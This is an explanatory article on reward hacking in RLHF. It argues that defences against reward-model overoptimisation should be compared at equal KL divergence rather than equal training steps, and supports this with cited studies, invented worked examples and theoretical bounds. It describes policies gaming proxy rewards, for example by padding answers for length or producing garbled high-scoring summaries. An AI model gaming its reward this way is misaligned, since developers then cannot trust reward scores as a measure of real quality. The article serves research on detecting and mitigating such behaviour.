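# Comparing reward-hacking mitigations at equal KL divergence instead of equal training steps

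## Proxy reward, gold reward and distance from the initial policy

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model learns to score well on the training reward without getting better at what its designers wanted, or while getting worse at it. It can happen because the reward is nearly always a proxy. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers of language models use a substitute, such as a second model trained to predict human ratings. To test one of the many proposed remedies, researchers typically train one model with it and one without, and often compare the two after the same number of training steps. An alternative is to compare them when both have moved equally far from the initial model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

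### From human preferences to a trained policy

The standard setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage RLHF recipe that OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The resulting model is the *initial policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects actions. For a language model, it is the probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

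Next comes the reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other: a gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means about 73%. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The fit is decent and far from perfect. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models picked the response that a new group of labellers preferred about 70% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

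In the third stage the policy trains against the reward model, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO repeats a loop:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm estimates an *advantage* for each choice the policy made, meaning how much better things turned out than a running prediction of the reward would suggest.
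3. Several passes of gradient ascent over the batch raise the probability of choices with positive advantage and lower the rest. A clip removes the incentive to push any probability more than a set fraction, say 20%, away from its value at the start of the loop.

A training step is one turn of this loop. Some people count gradient updates instead, which changes the number but little else as long as both runs use the same settings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers on 2 million responses in batches of 512, with four passes over each batch. That comes to about 3,900 steps.

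The clip in step 3 limits how far each update moves the policy from the one just before it. It does not limit the total distance from the initial policy, so a few thousand small updates can add up to a very large change.

### A case of hacking: longer answers

Reward models tend to score longer outputs higher. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the improvement made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

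A policy that trains against such a model can increase its reward by writing longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain comes from length. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for paragraph-length answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before PPO to 230 after it, and the reward rose by 0.82. When they compared old and new answers within length bins 20 tokens wide, the reward rose by 0.02, so about 2% of the improvement came from something other than length. They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred its answers to the initial policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model.

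How much of the reward gain comes from length varies with the data. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, just over half of the gain was unrelated to length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be better because they can hold more information, but they also warn that their simulated judges may share the bias toward length. Growing length is therefore some evidence that a policy has got worse, but establishing this requires a second measure of quality that training did not optimize.

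### Proxy reward and gold reward

The *proxy reward* is the imperfect reward that training maximises. Here it is the learned reward model, and in other setups it is a language-model judge. The *gold reward* stands in for true quality in an experiment and is not used in training. It might come from fresh human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead, because human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed. A reward is called "gold" because of how the experiment uses it, and it can have faults of its own.

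Proxy and gold reward usually rise together early in training but can diverge later. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers, each optimised more heavily against the same reward model, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. By then the summaries were very strange. One began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons", and the same misspellings and stock phrases appeared in summaries of unrelated posts, though the rough gist of each post survived.

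*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives essentially the same definition. Reward hacking is the broader term, because a policy may exploit the proxy, as the WebGPT policy seems to have done, well before gold reward starts to fall.

### KL divergence, with a worked example

A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, mostly ones that resemble the initial policy's. As the policy moves away, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, and its scores deserve less trust. Hence the interest in how far a policy has moved. For a single prompt, write $\pi_0$ for the initial policy and $\pi$ for the trained one. Then

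$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

and averaging over prompts gives the figure for the whole policy. In words: draw responses from the trained policy, note how many times likelier each one is than it was at the start, take logarithms, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose there are only two possible responses to a prompt, a short answer and a long one. The initial policy gives the short answer 80% of the time and the long one 20%. After some training the split is even. Then

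$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 \text{ nats}.$$

The order of the two policies matters, and swapping them gives 0.193. If training continues until the policy always gives the long answer, the KL from the initial policy reaches its maximum of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats, while the swapped version is infinite because the trained policy never produces a response that the initial policy often gave. So KL is not a true distance, though "KL distance" is a common shorthand, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual direction puts the trained policy first, which heavily penalizes responses that the initial policy would hardly ever have written.

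Real responses have dozens or hundreds of tokens, and the KL of a whole response adds up over them, so the values are larger than in the toy case. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one set of runs, and the garbled summaries above came from a policy at a KL of 250. The sum over all possible responses has far too many terms to compute, so in practice people estimate it from samples.

Nothing in the formula refers to quality. The even split costs 0.223 nats whether the long answers are excellent or padded.

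### The KL penalty and other defences

A *defence* is any change to the reward, the objective or the optimiser that is meant to reduce reward hacking. The commonest in RLHF, still the usual choice in 2026 according to Lambert, is the *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for distance from the initial policy. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

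where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of a nat. In the two-answer example, let the proxy reward be 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one, and set $\beta$ to 0.5:

| Share of long answers | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Reward minus 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (initial policy) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 65% | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
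| 100% | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the long answer. The penalty lowers that rate to about 65%, and a higher $\beta$ would keep it closer to 20%.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Its drawback is that it helps preserve the initial policy's bad behaviors as well as its good ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that, in one setting, raising the coefficient to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

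Most other defences belong to one of these families:

- Reward-model ensembles, the subject of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), score each response with several reward models and combine the results, so that one model's error counts for less.
- Reward shaping alters the score before the policy learns from it, for instance by deducting points for length, or, in *IR$^3$* (2026), by subtracting the part of the reward that a separate analysis attributes to hacking.
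- Changed regularisers still charge for movement but change how: *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers divergences other than KL, and *GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, uses a gated KL penalty that adapts during training.

Some recent recipes have no KL penalty. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert includes GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the examples and argues that rewards from automatic checking are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. Anyone who keeps a copy of the initial policy can still measure a run's KL divergence from it, even if the run has no penalty.

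### Where to compare two runs

Suppose two training runs share an initial policy and a proxy reward, but only one uses a defence against reward hacking. Gold reward changes during both runs, so an evaluator has to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, from one run to compare with which checkpoint from the other.

In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 reduced the average length of the final answers from 230 tokens to 120. The shorter answers suggest less padding, but the proxy reward also rose much less, by 0.20 instead of 0.82. The final figures alone don't show how the stronger penalty shortened the answers. It may have changed what the policy learned, or the ordinary run may have passed through much the same policy on its way to 230 tokens, and the penalty only kept the other run from going further.

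Researchers have chosen different points at which to compare models. *GARDO* shows images from its defended and undefended models after the same number of steps. *iADD* (2026), also about image generators, compares methods once at a fixed reward and once at a fixed diversity of output. Ziegler and colleagues, who were not testing a defence, found in 2019 that runs with the same penalty coefficient but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KLs, "making them hard to compare". For some experiments, they adjusted the coefficient during training to steer each run towards a chosen KL.

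When runs are compared at equal training steps, a defence that only slows the policy down can look helpful or harmful depending on the step chosen. Suppose gold reward follows the same curve against KL in both runs, rising until 20 nats and then falling. After 300 steps, the undefended run is at 20 nats and the defended run is at 5, so the defence looks harmful. After 1,000 steps, the undefended run is at 60 nats and the defended run is at 20, so the defence looks excellent. Compared at equal KL, the two runs always have the same gold reward.

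## How a defence can win by optimising less

A formula for the shared curve shows how large the error of an equal-step comparison can be. It also shows that a defence can win such a comparison while making hacking worse, or lose it despite working.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Let $d$ be the square root of KL, and let gold reward, counted from the initial policy's score, be

$$R(d) = d\,(1 - b \ln d).$$

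Gao and colleagues fitted curves of this form to their own reinforcement-learning runs, but the coefficients and speeds below are made up. The coefficient $b$ represents how exploitable the proxy reward is. With $b = 0.4$, gold reward peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. A larger $b$ lowers the peak and moves it to a smaller $d$.

The square root is convenient because $d$ behaves rather like a distance travelled. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew at a roughly constant rate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model's score rose approximately linearly with $d$.

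Four runs start from the same initial policy:

- *No defence*: $b$ is 0.4, and $d$ reaches 12 after 1,000 steps.
- *Slow*: $b$ is still 0.4, but $d$ grows half as fast. The "defence" does nothing else.
- *Harmful*: $b$ is 0.5, so the proxy is easier to exploit, and $d$ grows a third as fast.
- *Effective*: $b$ is 0.3, so the proxy is harder to exploit, and $d$ grows half as fast.

| Run | Step | $d$ | KL (nats) | Gold reward | No defence, same step | No defence, same KL |
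|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 250 | 3 | 9 | 1.68 | – | – |
| No defence | 1,000 | 12 | 144 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Slow | 250 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.26 | 1.68 | 1.26 |
| Slow | 1,000 | 6 | 36 | 1.70 | 0.07 | 1.70 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.78 |
| Effective | 250 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.26 |
| Effective | 1,000 | 6 | 36 | 2.77 | 0.07 | 1.70 |

At step 1,000, all three defences beat the undefended run by a wide margin, so reporting only this step would make all three look successful. The slow defence scores 1.70, against 0.07 for the undefended run. But the undefended run also scored 1.70 at step 500, so stopping it there would have given the same score for half the compute. The slow defence is behind the undefended run at step 250 and overtakes it near step 508.

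The harmful defence is more worrying because it beats the undefended run at step 1,000, 1.23 to 0.07, even though it makes the proxy easier to exploit. At 16 nats the undefended run scores 1.78, while the harmful run never scores above 1.36 at any KL. A team that adopted the harmful defence because of the equal-step result would therefore do worse than one that stopped the undefended run early.

The effective defence shows the opposite error. At step 250 it looks like a failure, scoring 1.32 against the undefended run's 1.68, because training hasn't yet gone far enough for the undefended run's extra speed to hurt its score. At equal KL, the defence wins narrowly at that stage and clearly at 36 nats. The curves lie close together near the start, so a comparison at very low KL can't distinguish good defences from bad ones. Of the defence's 2.70 lead at step 1,000, 1.63 comes from moving from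 144 nats to 36 along the undefended run's curve, and only 1.07 comes from the better curve.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty itself behaved much like the slow defence in their setting. Gold reward depended only on how much KL the policy had reached, whatever the penalty coefficient, and they compare the penalty's effect to early stopping. They also warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

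### Shrinking the reward

A defence can slow a run down without anyone having intended it. The simplest route is through the size of the rewards. Suppose a defence divides every reward by $c$ and leaves the KL coefficient $\beta$ alone. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{c}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - c\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big).$$

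Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximises it, so we can drop the $1/c$ on the right. This leaves the original objective with a KL coefficient of $c\beta$. Dividing the reward by $c$ therefore gives the same optimal policy as multiplying the KL penalty by $c$.

In the earlier two-answer example, where the long answer earned 1 and $\beta$ was 0.5, the best policy gave the long answer about 65% of the time. Cutting the reward for the long answer to 0.5 lowers that share to about 40% and the KL from 0.48 nats to 0.11. The proxy still scores the long answer higher as consistently as before. The policy would hack less if long answers were a hack, but it would also learn less if they were good.

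Without a KL penalty, $c$ has no effect on the best policy and can change only the speed. Under plain gradient ascent every update becomes $c$ times smaller, so with small steps the run follows the same path $c$ times more slowly. With $c = 2$, that is the slow defence in the table. Two standard parts of RLHF code can cancel the effect, however:

- *Advantage normalisation* subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides them by their standard deviation. If all the rewards are $c$ times smaller, so are the advantages and their standard deviation, and the quotient stays the same.
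- *Adam*, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Smaller gradients give a smaller estimate, and the update keeps its size.

Gao and colleagues use this property of Adam to argue that rescaling their reward models would probably not have affected their reinforcement-learning runs, nearly all of which had no KL penalty. They allow that other details of the algorithm could cause slight differences.

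The cancellation usually fails with a KL penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, implementations often spread the penalty over the tokens of a response and add the reward model's score at the end. The score and the penalty then feed into the same advantages, so normalisation can rescale their sum but can't restore the old ratio between them.

A defence that scales down rewards can slow optimisation in one team's run and have no effect on another's, depending on the training setup. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, normalises rewards among responses to the same prompt and usually adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, so normalisation removes any constant factor on the reward before the penalty is applied. Adjusting $\beta$ to keep KL near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, has a similar effect, and *Catastrophic Goodhart*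 (2024) describes the practice as common. If a defence halved the rewards in such a run, KL would fall below the target and the controller would lower $\beta$ to bring it back.

### Low reward variance

Defences usually shrink the reward gaps between some responses and leave other gaps unchanged; few divide every reward by the same constant. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this more general case using *reward variance*, which is the variance of the rewards across many responses drawn from the current policy for a single prompt. It is high when the reward model gives clearly different rewards to the responses the policy tends to produce.

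Two answers are enough to show why this matters for speed. Let the policy give the long answer with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is its only parameter, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two rewards. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[r] = p(1-p)\,\Delta^2.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 1$, the gradient is 0.16. Reducing the gap to 0.1 cuts the gradient to 0.016. Keeping the gap at 1 but starting from a policy that gives the long answer once in a thousand times cuts it to about 0.001, because nearly all the policy's answers then get the same reward. Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so training with the same reward model can be fast from one initial policy and slow from another.

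Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time for language models in general. Let $V$ be the average reward variance under the initial policy. The time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for both proxy and gold reward, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The real slowdown can be larger than the bound implies. For example, under plain gradient ascent without a penalty, dividing all rewards by $c$ cuts the variance by $c^2$ and makes the run $c$ times slower, but raises the bound only by a factor of $c^{2/3}$.

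### Ceilings, saturation and minimums

A ceiling on the reward reduces its variance late in training, once many responses score well. Suppose three responses score 2.0, 2.6 and 3.4. Under a ceiling of 2.5 they score 2.0, 2.5 and 2.5, so the reward no longer favours the third over the second. When almost every response reaches the ceiling, the reward provides almost no training signal, and any KL penalty outweighs what remains.

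A smooth ceiling does this gradually. If the score goes through a logistic function before the policy learns from it, a rise from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward and a rise from 4 to 5 adds 0.011. With a fixed $\beta$, further gains take about twenty times as much KL per unit of reward as they did at the start. Advantage normalisation weakens the effect when there is no penalty, because it magnifies the differences that remain in a batch.

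The experiments fit this account, though they don't prove it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) varied the KL coefficient and the reward ceiling. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and lowering the ceiling had a similar effect. *ODIN* (2024), which introduces a reward model trained to keep length out of its scores, found that the KL penalty made little difference once reward clipping was on. Both results would be expected if a ceiling and a KL penalty affect training in much the same way. *ODIN* also found that too large a KL coefficient worsened the win score, even though it kept answers from growing too long.

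The shape of the transformation also matters because it affects how fast the policy learns at each stage of the run. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* includes a reward that starts almost flat and then rises steeply to its ceiling. The policy trained on it had lower win rates early on and still hacked the reward later. Someone who looked only at an early checkpoint could easily have mistaken a policy that had learned little for one that resisted hacking.

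Besides slowing the policy down, a reward ceiling can also change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy always scores 2.5 and another scores 0 half the time and 6 the other half. Without a ceiling, the erratic policy has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.5. A ceiling of 2.5 lowers its average to 1.25, below that of the steady policy. If scores of 6 mostly come from errors in the reward model, the ceiling has removed an incentive to hack, and gold reward could be higher at the same KL.

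Something similar happens when a defence scores each response with several reward models and takes the lowest score, one of the methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A response must then please every model to score well. As a rough illustration, suppose each model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with variance 1. One model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The minimum of five has a standard deviation of about 1.20, and the average of five about 1.10. Both ways of combining the models narrow the spread, but all of the narrowing comes out of the error. One would expect the policy to move more slowly under a fixed penalty and also to gain more gold reward for each nat. (Real ensembles should show less of both, since their members share many of their errors. The five models in that paper had the same training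 data and differed in their random seeds.)

An equal-step comparison does not separate these two effects. The same paper gives some indication of how much speed can vary with the reward model. Its summary charts show gold reward after 3,000 PPO steps for all but the largest reward models, which have 1.3 billion parameters. Runs with those models got 6,000 steps because the policy optimised more slowly against them, and the differences between ensembles and single models were clearer in the longer runs, at higher KL. If every run had stopped at 3,000 steps, the charts would have understated the benefit of ensembles for the largest models.

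### The same runs against epochs and against KL

Razin and colleagues ran an experiment in which the order of the reward models depends on whether they are compared at equal KL divergence or equal training steps. Their gold reward was a published reward model called ArmoRM, and the policy was a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data. Each proxy correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the initial policy's responses.

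They then built a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This model still ranked every pair of responses correctly, but the gaps between their rewards nearly vanished on those prompts. On a common scale, its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five learned reward models.

Each reward model trained the policy for six epochs in three separate runs. At equal epochs, the perfectly accurate model did worse than less accurate ones because gold reward rose so slowly under it. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With enough training, though, the proxies' gains in gold reward levelled off sooner and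 could turn into losses.

When the same runs are plotted against KL, the perfectly accurate model does better, because the policy trained on it reached a given level of gold reward at a significantly smaller KL than policies trained on less accurate models. Plausibly, this policy learned almost nothing from half the prompts, but everything it did learn was correct. Like the effective defence at step 250 in the invented table, it is behind at equal training steps but ahead at equal KL.

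Razin and colleagues got similar results with a 1-billion-parameter policy and with a different gold reward. The low-variance model is artificial and nobody proposes it as a defence, but it shows that a large difference in speed can hide a difference in quality in real training runs. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change the results. They suggest that when variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and larger rewards amplify that noise too.

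### The case for equal steps

Developers pay for training steps rather than for KL divergence, and a developer with a fixed budget wants the best policy that the budget can buy. If the budget is one epoch, a somewhat inaccurate reward model that trains the policy quickly may be the better choice, and an equal-KL comparison would hide that. Razin and colleagues point out that developers commonly train for only a few epochs because gold reward can start to fall later.

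Slower optimisation can also help when a team can't measure gold reward during training and has to guess when to stop. In the invented example, the undefended run stays above a gold reward of 1.5 for about 420 steps and the slow run for about 850, so the guess can be less accurate. A lower learning rate would provide the same benefit without any new method, so the comparison ought to include that option.

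Equal steps are also only a rough stand-in for equal compute. Running five reward models takes more compute than running one, while a defence that keeps answers short reduces the compute per step because the policy generates fewer tokens. GPU-hours are a better unit for questions about budgets. A run also doesn't have to use its whole budget. If each run can take up to 1,000 steps and its best checkpoint is used, the undefended and slow runs in the example both get a gold reward of 1.79, the harmful defence gets 1.36, and the effective one gets 2.77. This ranking agrees with the one at equal KL, but finding the best checkpoint takes a measure of gold reward, which developers outside an experiment often don't have.

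Whether a defence makes the proxy harder to exploit is a separate question that doesn't depend on the budget. In the example, it depends only on $b$, which sets the curve. An equal-step result mixes the effect of $b$ with how fast each run moves along the curve, and comparing the runs at equal KL removes the effect of speed. Researchers who save checkpoints and record the step and KL of each can answer both questions from the same runs.

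## What theory says a KL budget limits

An evaluator could also control for how quickly policies change by matching runs on another measure, such as how far their weights have moved. The case for KL is stronger because KL limits how much reward a policy can gain. It also limits how much of that gain can be false if the reward's errors meet a certain condition, which real rewards may not meet.

### The best policy at each KL

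Take a single prompt and the usual objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from its known solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big].$$

Multiplying each response's initial probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the *tilted* policy. In the two-answer example with $\beta$ at 0.5, the long answer's 0.2 becomes $0.2 \times 7.39 = 1.48$ and the short answer's value stays at 0.8. The long answer's share is then 1.48 out of 2.28, or 65%, as in the earlier table.

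To see why no policy does better, take logarithms of the formula, solve for $r$ and substitute it into the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \log Z_\beta - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The last term can only reduce the total, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$.

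No policy with KL at or below that of $\pi_\beta$ has a higher expected reward, because it would then also score higher on the objective that $\pi_\beta$ maximizes. Lowering $\beta$ from a very large value towards zero therefore traces a frontier of the highest expected reward available at each KL. The frontier's slope at any point is $\beta$, which falls as KL grows, so each extra nat adds less expected reward than the one before.

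Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give the exact gain at each point, which is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the divergences are 0.474 and 0.423 nats, so the gain is 0.449, which is the rise from 20% to 64.9%.

The frontier depends on the reward being optimized. Rescaling a reward only changes the effective $\beta$, so two runs that differ only in reward scale and reach their best policies have the same policy, and therefore the same gold reward, at equal KL. A defence that changes the *relative* rewards of responses produces a different family of policies, whose gold reward at a given KL can be higher or lower.

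### How much error fits in a budget

Let the error $\delta(x,y)$ be the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The proxy overstates policy $\pi$'s improvement over $\pi_0$ by the increase in average error, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\delta]$.

A limit on this rise needs an assumption about the errors among the initial policy's responses. The usual one is that they are *sub-Gaussian* with spread $s$. Writing $\mu$ for the mean error, this means

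$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp\big(t(\delta - \mu)\big)\big] \le \exp(t^2 s^2/2) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Roughly, large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If the errors are normal, $s$ is their standard deviation. If they all lie within an interval of width $w$, then $s = w/2$ always works, though a smaller value may also work.

Now put the error in place of the reward in the identity above. Since the last term can only subtract,

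$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta] - \mu \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp\big((\delta-\mu)/\beta\big)\big] \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

This holds for every positive $\beta$, and the choice that makes the right side smallest, $\beta = s/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, gives

$$\text{proxy gain} - \text{gold gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, the proxy can overstate the gain by at most $0.5 \times \sqrt{16} = 2.0$ at 8 nats and by at most $0.5 \times \sqrt{64} = 4.0$ at 32 nats. If the proxy has risen by 3.0 at 8 nats, gold reward has risen by at least 1.0. If it has risen by 3.5 at 32 nats, gold reward may have fallen by as much as 0.5. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues credit Youssef Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure with proving a bound of this form for the gain in a reward. The argument for the error is the same.)

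The number of steps, the learning rate and the optimiser don't appear in the bound, so two policies with the same KL have the same limit whether they got there in 100 steps or 10,000. The bound also doesn't assume that errors are unrelated to quality. The actual gap may be far smaller than the bound, though.

### What equal KL isolates

At equal KL, the factor $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same for both runs, so their limits can differ only if $s$ differs. A defence that makes the reward more accurate lowers $s$, while one that only slows training leaves $s$ unchanged and lowers the KL reached by a given step.

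The earlier illustration of ensembles, with normally distributed gold reward and independent errors, all of variance 1, shows this with exact numbers. The mean of five models has an error variance of 0.2. For tilted policies the gains follow directly from the formula:

| Proxy reward | KL at $\beta = 0.354$ | Gold gain at $\beta = 0.354$ | Gold gain at 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 8.0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
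| One model, rewards halved | 2.0 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Mean of five models | 4.8 | 2.83 | 3.65 |

At equal KL, halving the rewards has no effect and averaging five reward models helps, but a comparison at equal coefficients makes halving look harmful and averaging look useless. Comparing proxy rewards would also be misleading. At 8 nats, the proxy gain is 5.66 with a single model and 4.38 with the average of five, which is lower because it includes less error.

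In this example, gold reward never falls, however far the policy moves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves more generally that if error and gold reward are independent and both are light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's gold reward grows without bound as $\beta$ goes to zero. Yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes this to dependence between error and gold reward, since whatever gives a response very high error may also make it worse than average.

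Even an unbiased proxy can fail this way. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality, but they are large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for an extremely high proxy score then picks middling responses that happen to have large positive errors, and quality stops improving.

### Proxy error and ensembles at equal coefficients

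Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove two results about defective rewards that seem to bear directly on defences. They compare a policy tilted towards the gold reward with one tilted towards the proxy and bound the difference in gold reward by

$$C_\beta \times \mathrm{sd}(\text{gold reward}) \times \mathrm{rms}(\text{error}),$$

where both the standard deviation and the root-mean-square error refer to the initial policy's responses. A more accurate proxy therefore has a smaller guaranteed loss. They also show that if one averages $n$ reward models, drawn independently and each correct on average for every response, the expected loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times as many models halve the bound.

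Both results hold $\beta$ fixed, but the two policies generally have different KLs, which can hide the whole effect. In the normal example, a policy tilted towards the gold reward at $\beta = 0.354$ gains 2.83, the same as the one tilted towards a single faulty model, so the loss is zero. But the gold-tilted policy uses 4 nats instead of 8, and would gain 4.0 at 8 nats. The theorems are correct, but they don't give the amount of gold reward a defence adds at a given KL.

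The constant $C_\beta$ is also very large under weak penalties. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the proof gives $C_\beta = \exp(2/\beta)/\beta$, unless the initial policy's probabilities give a smaller value. This formula equals 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and nearly 5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$, while the true loss cannot exceed 2. The bound at best suggests why weak penalties lead to hacking, because it allows a large loss but doesn't show that one occurs.

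The assumption about ensembles is the more serious problem in practice. If every reward model overrates long answers, averaging does not remove that error, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues list systematic bias as future work. If half of each model's error variance in the normal example is common to all five models, the gold gain at 8 nats is 3.16 instead of 3.65, and adding more models cannot raise it above 3.27.

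A reward model can have large errors even when it fits its training data perfectly. Suppose labellers never compare an answer that used a search tool with one that didn't. Adding 10 points to the reward of every answer that used the tool wouldn't change the difference in reward within any compared pair, so the training loss would stay the same. But a policy trained on that reward would learn to use the tool every time. Accuracy on held-out pairs collected the same way wouldn't reveal the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that labellers should record how strongly they prefer a response.

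### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root bound fails if very large errors are too common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $\exp(-tx)$ for every positive $t$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but normal and exponential distributions are not.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy rewards of the initial policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy can exceed any target for mean proxy reward within any KL budget, however small. The result applies to language-model training, where each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. If gold reward is light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy, gold reward ends up no higher than the initial policy's as KL shrinks to zero.

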